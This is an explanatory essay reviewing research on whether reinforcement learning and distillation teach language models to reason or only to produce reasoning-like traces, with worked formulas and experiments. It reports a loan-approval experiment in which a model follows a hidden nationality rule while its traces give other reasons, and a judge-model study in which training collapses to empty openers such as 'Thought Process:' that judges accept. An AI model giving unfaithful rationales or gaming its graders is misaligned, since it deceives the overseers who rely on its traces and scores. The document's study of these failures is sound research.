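# Whether reinforcement learning and distillation teach language models to reason or only to sound as if they do

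## What would it mean to learn the form of reasoning without the substance?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Since 2024, when OpenAI released its model o1, developers have trained many models to write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, or a trace. Models that write traces do much better in mathematics, programming and science than models that answer immediately. In May 2026, a trace-writing model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts.

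Researchers agree that the results are real but disagree about what the training teaches. A model's reasoning trace may contain sound steps that produce the answer. It may also have the length, vocabulary and layout of sound reasoning when its steps are wrong or don't produce the answer. A model that had learned only to write traces of the second kind would have learned the form of reasoning without the substance.

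### How developers build a reasoning model

Language models read and write text in tokens, short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the model repeats the process with that token added to its input. A trace can therefore work like scratch paper. Once the model has written "161", later steps can use that number, though they don't have to.

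Training starts with a very large collection of text, mostly from the internet. Over weeks or months, the developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts the next token well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, calls the result by its standard name, a base model. Its training text included many worked solutions, but it has not been trained specifically to solve problems.

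Supervised fine-tuning comes next in most training recipes. The developer collects questions with written-out reasoning and answers, then adjusts the weights so that the model reproduces these examples token by token. When the examples come from a stronger model, this is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate its teacher's output. According to the same survey, some researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples.

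Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no examples of reasoning. The model makes several attempts at each question, and a program compares each final answer with the known one or, for code, runs the attempt against tests. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known demonstration. The company applied RLVR to a base model without fine-tuning it first, using 16 attempts per question. The reward depended on the final answer and on whether the reasoning appeared between the required markers, but not on what the reasoning contained. Accuracy on the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the reasoning traces grew longer even though length was not rewarded.

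Developers usually combine these methods. In the common two-stage version, which *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes, they fine-tune the model on a small set of questions with reasoning and answers, then apply RLVR using a larger set with answers only. DeepSeek repeated both stages for the model it finally released. It fine-tuned the model on thousands of conversational traces, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it on its own filtered output, and applied reinforcement learning again. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert treats this as the clearest public documentation of such a recipe and puts the second fine-tuning set at about 800,000 examples. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report on a model meant for personal devices, describes a newer variant in which the fine-tuned student writes its own attempts and a larger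 teacher evaluates them step by step. The developers found that this intermediate stage made the later reinforcement learning work better.

The checking program in RLVR compares answers and has no access to judgment, so a model could learn form without substance at that stage as well as in fine-tuning. The common view that fine-tuning teaches form and RLVR teaches judgment, which Verma (2026) states in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, is therefore too simple.

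### Two measuring tools

Much of the evidence comes as a figure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers use a formula from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They draw a larger number n of attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

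pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and the reported figure is the average over all problems. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states the formula's assumptions, which are that the attempts are independent draws and that n is reasonably large relative to k. A low pass@1 with a high pass@5 means that the model can produce a correct answer but seldom does. The model may still be unable to produce a correct derivation, because blind guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options succeeds at least once in ten tries 94% of the time.

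The other tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while it processes text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a model would finally choose, and applied them at successive points along its trace. On easy questions that mostly call for recall, the probes could often identify the choice near the beginning, long before a second model could tell it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved as the trace went on. The simplest probe design failed at this task where a more elaborate one succeeded, so a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not act on the information the probe detects.

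### Validity, use and transfer

"Substance" is too vague to test directly, but it covers at least three properties that an experiment could test. A reasoning trace is valid if each step follows from the question and the earlier steps. It is used if the answer depends on the steps, so that changing one would change what comes after. The method transfers if it works on new problems, such as longer numbers or an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

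One of these properties can be present without the others, partly because they belong to different things. Validity is a property of the text, so anyone who knows the subject can check it without knowing what produced it. Use is a fact about a particular model writing a particular trace. Transfer concerns a model's behaviour over a range of problems.

Suppose a model has correctly answered that 23 × 17 is 391, in one of the ways below. The last column gives the result when an experimenter stops the model after the second product, adds 10 to that product, and lets the model continue.

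| Trace | Steps as written | Valid? | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked | 23 × 10 = 230; 23 × 7 = 161; 230 + 161 = 391 | Yes | 401 |
| Recited | 23 × 10 = 230; 23 × 7 = 161; 230 + 161 = 391 | Yes | 391 |
| Lucky | 23 × 10 = 240; 23 × 7 = 151; 240 + 151 = 391 | No | 401 |

Most people who read a model's working imagine a worked trace, in which the model adds the two products and a different product would give a different total. A recited trace has exactly the same text, so no reader could tell the two apart. But the model had already settled on 391 before it wrote the first step, perhaps because this multiplication was common in its training data, and the steps had no effect on the answer.

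In the lucky trace, one product is ten too high and the other ten too low, so the errors cancel. The answer does depend on the steps, because when the experimenter corrects 151 to 161, the model gets the problem wrong. A checking program that looks only for 391 would reward all three traces.

None of this shows whether the skill transfers to new kinds of problems. If the model behind the worked trace had learned only to split the second number into tens and ones, it might drop the hundred in 23 × 117 and answer 391 again instead of 2,691. This could happen even if its steps were valid and it used them on every two-digit problem. A model could also multiply unfamiliar numbers reliably by some internal routine while its written steps contributed nothing. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model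 from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. It got the answer partly from internal features that work like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying digits from column to column. The model gave this explanation after answering, so it wasn't a reasoning trace, but it shows that a model can describe a correct method while using a different one internally.

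### The same patterns in real models

Such mismatches also occur when real models do arithmetic of this size. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had three models with eight or nine billion weights multiply two-digit numbers by writing out two partial products and their sum. They changed one partial product by up to nine, checked whether the sum changed accordingly, and trained a probe on the outcomes. By this measure, Qwen3-8B wrote a coherent trace and took its answer from it in 58.4% of cases. In another 23.6%, the trace was coherent but the answer came from direct recall, compared with 15.8% for Gemma2-9B. Llama3.1-8B more often made the opposite error. In 26.2% of its cases, the answer came from the written products, but the trace misstated their sum.

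These shares are estimates, since the study's probes classified between 83% and 91% of held-out cases correctly. "Coherent" is also a weaker standard than "valid". Hong and colleagues checked whether the two products added up to the stated total, not whether the products themselves were right, so the lucky trace would have passed.

A model's use of its trace can vary from line to line. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned a small model to multiply digit by digit and then overwrote single numbers in its traces. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, the model went on to write 59471 instead of 59451, as expected if it was using the written carry. When it had to multiply by 1, though, it sometimes copied the other number and ignored the altered digit. A version trained to answer without any steps began to have difficulty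 only with three-digit by three-digit problems. Even a small model may therefore not need the trace for something like 23 × 17, and in such cases recitation can go unnoticed.

### Why no single test is enough

Grading the steps would pass the recited trace and fail the lucky one, whereas altering the steps to see if the answer changes would do the opposite. Testing the model on new problems would expose a method that does not carry over, but success would not show whether the written steps led to the answer. If a model solves an open research problem, it cannot have recalled the answer, so something carried over, but the solution alone does not show what part the trace played.

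Other researchers make slightly different distinctions and reach the same conclusion. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask whether a trace contains enough to determine the answer, whether it captures everything in the question that influenced the answer, and whether changing it changes the answer. They point out that these conditions are logically independent and that establishing the last one requires intervening on the trace, not just reading it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, distinguish traces that an outsider can check from traces that the model relies on, and find that RLVR guarantees neither.

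In much of this literature, a trace is "faithful" if it correctly reports what led to the answer. This is stricter than requiring the trace to influence the answer, because a trace can do that and still omit what decided it. Barez and colleagues imagine a question about the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, with a false hint added that these sum to 32. A model may go through the geometry properly, copy 32 at the last step and never mention the hint. Faithfulness does not strictly require validity, however, since a trace can accurately report bad reasoning, including poor arithmetic that happens to reach the right answer.

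These tests don't address whether a model is conscious or "really thinks". People also disagree about whether "reasoning" is the right word for what the models do, but the tests don't require an answer to either question. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whatever they call it.

### What depends on the answer

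If models learn the form without the substance, test scores will overstate what they can do. A model may answer every familiar problem correctly and fail on a slightly different one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and usefulness in practice, and gives contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, as one cause. A recited trace will also falsely reassure people who read traces to check a model's work, because it describes a process that never took place. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers that involve chains of thought, and found that 21.7% relied on the trace as an account of how the model worked to support a central claim. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

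Such trust is sometimes justified. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which traces tended to be faithful when the model needed them to perform well, and Boppana and colleagues' results on harder questions fit that pattern. Outside researchers cannot easily establish how far any of this holds for the strongest systems, because many of the negative findings come from small open models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models.

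## How can training reward the look of reasoning?

Neither distillation nor RLVR checks whether one reasoning step follows from another when calculating how to change the model's weights. Distillation uses the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's text, while RLVR uses a single score for each attempt.

### Distillation scores one token at a time

For each token of the teacher's trace, the program takes the probability that the student gave it, having read everything before it, and turns this into a penalty, the cross-entropy loss. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, write out the standard formula. For a question x and a teacher's text of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the loss is

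L = − Σ log P(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}), summed over t = 1 … T

A token adds 0.01 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 99%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 3.0 if it gave 5%. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the total. It applies the same formula to a comma, to the "let" of "let me check" and to the digit on which the answer depends.

Stock phrases are easier for a student model to learn than the results of calculations, because they recur. If 10,000 traces contain "let me check that", nearly all of them push the weights in the same direction. Results change with the problem, so a trace about 23 × 7 needs 161 where a trace about 34 × 8 needs 272. The student gets better at predicting such results only if it has, or finds, a way to calculate them. It can therefore pick up its teacher's phrasing well before it can work out the answers.

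Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, used this difference to sort tokens automatically. Their examples came from tool use, where a model writes a short thought and then calls a piece of software. They shuffled 1% of the examples so that the answers no longer matched the questions, then fine-tuned a model on them. Phrases such as "I should call" became easier for this model to predict, since they fit any question. Words that depended on the question, such as "smart_phones" in the name of a tool, became harder to predict.

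Ye and colleagues then adjusted the loss to give more weight to whichever group of tokens the model was predicting worse, usually the question-dependent ones. An eight-billion-parameter model's average score on four tests rose from 52.5 to 59.3, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had given too much weight to boilerplate. Sorting the tokens into groups depends on stock phrases varying little between examples.

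A low average loss can hide poor performance on the tokens that matter. For example, five tokens in a 200-token trace might record the hard decisions. A fluent student assigns 98% probability to each of the teacher's routine tokens but only 20% to each of those five, while a steady student assigns 94% to every token. Both have an average loss of about 0.06. The steady student has a 73% chance of writing all five decisive tokens as the teacher did, compared with 0.03% for the fluent student.

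In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on about 500,000 mathematics problems, once with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and once with traces from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Every trace reached the right answer. The loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on DeepSeek's traces and at around 0.6 on OpenAI's, yet all four models did better on mathematics tests after learning from OpenAI's. The gap was widest for Llama3.1-8B, which averaged 50.5% with OpenAI's traces and 29.5% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's traces contained a larger share of easily predicted tokens, including simple sums, which lowered the average loss.

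The same study suggests that "wait" may not be just another stock phrase, because words like it stayed hard to predict during training. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek's traces, the share of tokens with a loss below 0.1 (a probability above about 90%) rose from roughly 55% to 75%. The tokens that stayed hard included words that mark a turn in the argument, such as "Perhaps" and "Another", or "Wait" and "Actually" in OpenAI's traces. For a representative set of these words from DeepSeek's traces, the average loss fell from 3.54 to 1.53, equivalent to a typical probability rising from 3% to 22%. A student can easily write such words but has trouble predicting when its teacher will use them. It could learn roughly how often the teacher changes course without learning what in the working prompts the change.

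*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus on how to interpret such figures: uncertain tokens may mark real forks in the reasoning or only the model's own uncertainty. The figures also depend on whose text the model is reading. According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), reasoning models give "wait" an average probability of 88% where they write it themselves. The average is high partly because models mostly write tokens to which they assign a high probability.

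### Reinforcement learning scores the whole attempt

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares a model's attempts at the same question with one another. In the simplest version, an attempt earns a reward r of 1 if the checking program accepts its answer and 0 otherwise. For a group of G attempts, GRPO turns the reward of attempt i into an "advantage":

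A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the group's mean estimates how well the model usually does on the question, so a positive advantage marks a better attempt than usual. Dividing by the standard deviation (std) puts rewards of different sizes on one scale. The program then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. The full formula also limits how much one update can change the model and penalizes drift from a reference copy.

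Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 23 × 17, and four of them arrive at 391.

| Attempts | Steps as written | Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound | 23 × 10 = 230; 23 × 7 = 161; 230 + 161 = 391 | 391 | 1 | +1 |
| One flawed | 23 × 10 = 240; 23 × 7 = 151; 240 + 151 = 391 | 391 | 1 | +1 |
| One careful, with a slip | 23 × 10 = 230; 23 × 7 = 161; 230 + 161 = 381 | 381 | 0 | −1 |
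| Three guesses | None | 371 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) defines it. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1.

When the reward depends on the outcome alone, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. The flawed attempt therefore gets +1 for "23 × 10 = 240", just as the sound attempts do for "23 × 10 = 230". The careful attempt gets −1 for both of its correct products because it went wrong in the last addition. If it had checked the second product, that check would also have received −1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the difficulty as "one final reward supervises many tokens". Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and rewards for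 individual steps, which a later section covers, are one response to it.

Some of these errors cancel even within the group. The advantages add up to +2 for "23 × 10 = 230", which appears in three successes and one failure, and to +1 for "23 × 10 = 240". Over many questions, sound steps lead to correct answers more often than unsound ones, and a theorem discussed later shows that, under certain assumptions, outcome rewards then favour correct reasoning.

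If only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, each of its tokens would have received an advantage of about +2.6, and each token in the seven failures about −0.4. The successful attempt would have received this large push even if it reached the right answer through two errors that cancelled. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

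### When a phrase becomes more common

One group of attempts says little about where training leads, so it helps to work out the average effect. Suppose that at some point in a trace the model either writes "let me check" or goes straight on. It writes the phrase with probability p, which depends on a raw score z, called a logit, through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Let S₁ be the success rate of attempts with the phrase and S₀ the success rate of attempts without it. The expected reward is

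J = p·S₁ + (1 − p)·S₀

As z rises, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). The slope of the expected reward is therefore

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(S₁ − S₀)

On average, training moves z in the direction of this slope. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the steps but not their average direction.

If the phrase makes no difference to success, S₁ equals S₀ and the slope is zero. So if the checker scores only the answer, a phrase that is only for show earns the model no extra reward on average. If the model writes the phrase half the time and it raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, the slope is 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025. If the phrase helps just as much but the model writes it only 1% of the time, the slope is about 0.001, so even a useful phrase spreads slowly when the model rarely writes it.

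The formula includes the size of the benefit but not the reason for it. "Let me check" might lead the model to recompute a product and catch a mistake. It might also help by giving the model more tokens to compute with, steering it towards the style of carefully worked solutions, or leading to a clearly laid out answer that the checking program can read. If the gain in success is the same, training reinforces the phrase equally in all these cases, so it can reinforce text even when the text isn't valid and the model doesn't do what the words describe.

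### Why useless text can stay

A slope of zero means that training neither favours a useless phrase nor removes it, but chance alone will change how often the phrase appears. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed and a useless phrase appears in four of the eight at random. Of the 70 equally likely placements, 17 put the phrase in three or four of the successes, which makes it more common, and another 17 make it less common. These changes tend to cancel over many groups, but nothing restores the phrase to its original frequency.

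A model also uses the same weights for many tasks. If "let me check" helps with difficult algebra, the update that makes it more likely there will probably make it more likely in simple addition too, where it may do nothing. A phrase can also persist after it stops helping. Once the model writes it 99% of the time, p(1 − p) is close to zero, and if the phrase no longer helps, S₁ − S₀ is zero too, so the reward does little to remove it. The penalty for drifting from the reference copy can also preserve such habits, since a copy that learned from a teacher's traces already writes the teacher's stock phrases.

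Some reward schemes directly reward the appearance of reasoning, as DeepSeek's did by rewarding the required markers. *APO* (2025) gives the total reward as the accuracy reward plus a weighted format reward. Even a tiny format reward can matter. Qi and colleagues trained small models to read several candidate answers and produce a final one, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.05 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. If all eight attempts at a question are wrong and only one has the right format, dividing by the standard deviation gives that attempt an advantage of about +2.6, the same as a lone correct answer would get among seven zeros. One trained model often just repeated the placeholder text in the part meant for thinking.

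Many schemes also have no penalty for length. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that when training optimises only the final answer, the reasoning tokens face no specific constraint as long as they serve that answer. The usual GRPO formula even reduces the per-token penalty for longer failures, because it divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token failure contributes −0.01, but each token of a 1,000-token failure contributes only −0.001. For successes, the same division favours short attempts, so the net effect on length depends on how often the model fails.

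*Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) describes reasoning traces that lengthen, peak and then shorten as models train on a task. After training, the models performed just as well when the researchers removed the reasoning, so some of the reasoning they still produced was no longer necessary.

### Vestigial reasoning and the loan experiment

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an essay from April 2025, calls this leftover text vestigial reasoning. It compares reinforcement learning to evolution, which can leave an animal with organs it no longer needs. Early in training, writing out a reason may help a model reach the rewarded answer. Later, the model may learn to reach that answer internally. The written reason then brings no more benefit, but nothing removes it.

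The essay also makes the stronger claim that training reinforces reasoning because it correlates with reward, whether or not it causes the reward. The slope formula supports this only in part. When the preceding text is the same, chance decides whether the model writes a phrase, much as in a randomised trial. Over enough attempts, any difference in success between those with the phrase and those without it therefore reflects the phrase's effect. A correlation without a causal effect can still change the weights through small samples or shared weights, but it does not push them steadily by itself. The formula fits well with the weaker claim that text can persist after it stops helping.

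The main example is *Do models say what they learn?*, by Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025), who call the research preliminary. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with seven billion weights, to recommend whether to approve loans. Each application gave the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The researchers instructed the model to analyze each application carefully and make a recommendation, but based the reward for that recommendation on a hidden rule: approve every Canadian and reject every American. They used GRPO with groups of eight, giving up to 2 points for a recommendation that matched the rule and up to 1 point for format and a valid answer.

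The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. Its traces never gave nationality as a reason. Nationality appeared in the traces in 43.9% of cases, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly where they restated the application. The researchers also submitted one application twice, changing only the nationality of the applicant, a 65-year-old man who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model recommended approval when he was Canadian, and its trace described the deficit as a minor concern. When he was American, it recommended rejection, with a trace that described a relatively high risk of default.

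A further test suggests that the traces did affect the recommendations. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 traces that did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in each application and left the traces unchanged. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same, so the model mostly followed the trace even when it contradicted the rule. When they let the model add to the trace before deciding, 75% stayed the same. When they deleted the second half of the trace and let the model rewrite it, only about 37% did.

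For *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Arditi also made the trained model answer without a trace. It still followed the rule in 73.6% of cases with the original instructions, and in 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Guessing would have matched the rule about half the time. Arditi concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and that the rate fell from 99.5% because the format was unfamiliar. The drop could equally mean that the trace still contributed to the model's answers. Together, the tests suggest that the model could usually apply the rule directly, but tended to follow the trace when there was one.

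One reader of the experiment objected that the model probably made its decision before writing the trace, then used the trace as a convenient record from which to read its answer. On this view, longer or more varied training would teach the model to ignore the trace. Arditi agreed that the trace worked like a stored copy of the decision, but replied that the model did rely on it in the training they had studied. Nobody in the exchange tested what longer training would do.

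The model used its traces in this experiment, but they were not valid. The slope formula explains how training could produce such traces. Text that plays down a Canadian's deficit makes "approve" more likely at the end, so it raises the success rate even if the argument is poor. Stating the real rule would also have raised the success rate, but training can reinforce only what the model writes, and the model seems never to have written that rule.

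Other hidden rules gave results that fit this account. Before training, the researchers measured whether traces that relied on a given attribute tended to reach the rewarded answer. Training tended to make such reasoning more common where they did and less common where they did not. Under one rule, which approved only applicants who spent more than they earned, the model learned to describe a surplus of $90 as too small to support a loan and a deficit of $940 as not significant.

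These results come from one model on a task that needs no reasoning, and earlier training may have discouraged that model from citing nationality. On questions that do need reasoning, text that looks redundant can be useful. *VERS* (2026) reports a test in which a model typically reasoned for about 540 tokens before giving the same answer at four checks in a row, then continued for about 2,400 more if allowed to. Stopping it once the answer had settled lowered its accuracy, so the later text was not all padding learned in training.

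### When a judge rewards the look itself

The checkers described so far look only at whether the answer is correct, and simple checking programs often fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. In one comparison in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a rule-based program judged about 67% of answers correctly, while OpenAI's o1 judged about 96% correctly. Developers therefore sometimes use a language model as the judge. It receives the question, the response from the model being trained and a reference answer, and decides whether the response matches the reference.

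Zhao and colleagues discovered a weakness in this arrangement when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge, and the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 separate questions, 94% of the trained model's outputs contained only the words "Thought Process:", and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these outputs correct.

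In the slope formula, S₁ is the success rate the judge reports, not the true one. Training will therefore favor an empty opener with a reported success rate of 90% over real attempts that succeed less often. A program that checks the final answer would have given the opener no reward.

The researchers then gave judges ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. The questions came from five test sets, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general knowledge. A false positive means the judge accepted one of these responses as correct.

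| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for any response and test set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Claude 4 Sonnet wrongly accepted a blank space as an answer on 57.7% of problems in one mathematics set, more often than it accepted any opener that sounds like reasoning. But "Thought process:" was among the openers that most reliably got wrong answers accepted, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it on 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the test set. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger commercial models made this mistake much less often on average.

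Within the Qwen2.5 family, the larger judges, with 32 and 72 billion weights, accepted more empty responses than those with 7 and 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge tends to solve the question itself and then compare the reference with its own solution instead of with the response. In line with this, hiding the question from Qwen2.5-72B cut its average false positive rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero, but on a set of more open-ended questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five tries did not reliably help, and on school arithmetic it raised the rate to 95.5%.

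Training the judge worked better. The researchers took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each and labelled it as wrong. A seven-billion-parameter judge trained on these and 160,000 ordinary examples accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average, with no loss of accuracy on real ones. The researchers did not test whether judges also give credit for phrases that usually come later in a trace, such as those announcing a check or a change of approach.

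## Does a student model need its teacher's reasoning to be correct?

Developers who distil reasoning usually discard any teacher trace that ends in a wrong answer, because they assume a student will learn mistakes from mistaken reasoning. The training loss measures only how well the student predicts the trace, whether or not the trace is correct. Several research groups have tested the assumption by training students on traces that were wrong, scrambled or about a different problem.

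### Wrong answers and random digits

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 billion weights, on 4,618 mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model. All the traces ended in the right answer. They then trained fresh copies of the student, each on traces with one particular fault, and gave every copy the same four mathematics tests.

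| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

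The student scored 3.2 points lower when trained on traces with wrong answers. About 2.5 of those points come from AIME 2024, where it solved nine of the 30 problems instead of 12. With so few problems, a gap of this size could be partly noise. A wrong final answer is also weak evidence that the earlier steps were wrong, because one slip near the end can spoil an otherwise sound trace.

Replacing 70% of the digits with random ones does more visible harm, producing statements such as "1+1=3", yet it lowered the score by only 4.3 points. A random digit matches the original one time in ten, so the right digit still appears about 37% of the time, and each of the nine wrong digits about 7% of the time. A student that minimises its loss on this data will still learn that the right digit is the most probable one, which may explain the small drop. When every digit is random, all ten are equally probable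 whatever the question, so the student learns to write digits at random.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the wrong-answer test with more data and more students. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 traces for each of 3,000 problems, and 22,222 of the traces had right answers while 25,778 had wrong ones. Qwen and Llama students trained only on the wrong-answer traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the right-answer traces, and 94.7% of their improvement. On tests of science, general knowledge and programming, the two groups of students had average scores about one point apart.

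The students did more than memorise what they read. After training only on wrong answers, a student with four billion parameters improved by 21.5 points on the same problems it had trained on, compared with 23.3 points after training on right answers. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on traces for 444 problems that it could already solve in at least seven of eight tries. Its test scores rose about as much as they did after training on 3,000 random problems.

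Their explanation, the "behavioral hypothesis", is that distillation mainly teaches a student to organise what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step work. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that the untrained student did as well as the distilled one on one set of olympiad problems when it had between 2 and 16 attempts at each problem and a checker picked out the correct one. If the hypothesis is right, how well a student tolerates its teacher's errors depends on what it already knows. A model may disregard a teacher's wrong product if it can already multiply, but otherwise it has no basis for correcting the error.

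### Steps in the wrong order

To damage the connections between steps, Li and colleagues had another language model split each trace wherever it contained a check or a change of approach. They then shuffled, deleted or replaced some or all of the steps and left the final solution intact. Damaging a third of the steps lowered the student's score by 2.6 to 4.0 points, about as much as corrupting 70% of the digits. Damaging all of them eliminated the benefit of training or left the student worse than before.

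These students still picked up their teacher's manner. After training on traces with 67% of the steps deleted, the student used words such as "wait" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much text, but scored 3.2 points lower on average. A student that learned from shuffled traces opened more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before it had written anything to reconsider. Students that learned from replaced steps sometimes announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". Each replacement step came from a correct trace, so correct steps were not enough when they did not belong together.

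Orderly solutions were not enough either. When the researchers trained the same model on short, textbook-style solutions, its average score fell from 56.7% to 43.8%. Unlike the short solutions, the long traces included failed attempts and recoveries from them.

### Traces from unrelated mazes

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, because a program can verify every step of that task, while natural language is hard to check automatically. The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore. A\* repeatedly picks the cell with the smallest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left, then adds that cell's neighbours to the list. The trace records each operation with the cell's coordinates and both distances, so a program can replay it and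 check that every operation was legal.

The models had about 380 million weights, which started at random values, so everything they learned came from the mazes. Some trained on 500,000 mazes with correct paths and correct traces. Others trained on the same mazes and paths, but each maze came with the trace of a different maze. The researchers did this separately for branching mazes without loops and for grids with randomly placed walls. They also tested the models on cave-like mazes, a type none had trained on.

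| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct paths, same type of maze | Correct paths, caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Branching | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Branching | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did as well as the others or better, and much better in the caves. In a smaller experiment, models trained with a quarter, half or three quarters of their traces swapped found fewer correct paths than models trained on only correct or only swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that a consistent pattern in the training traces matters more than their meaning.

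Models that had seen only correct traces also made mistakes on the way to correct paths. On familiar mazes, 2.3% of correct paths followed an invalid trace for the branching type and 18.9% for random walls. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, 48.2% of correct paths followed an invalid trace. The check is strict because a single malformed entry invalidates a trace that may be thousands of tokens long, and malformed entries were among the most common faults. Reinforcement learning raised the random-wall model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The branching-maze model also became more accurate, but its traces stayed valid.

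### Right answers after wrong traces

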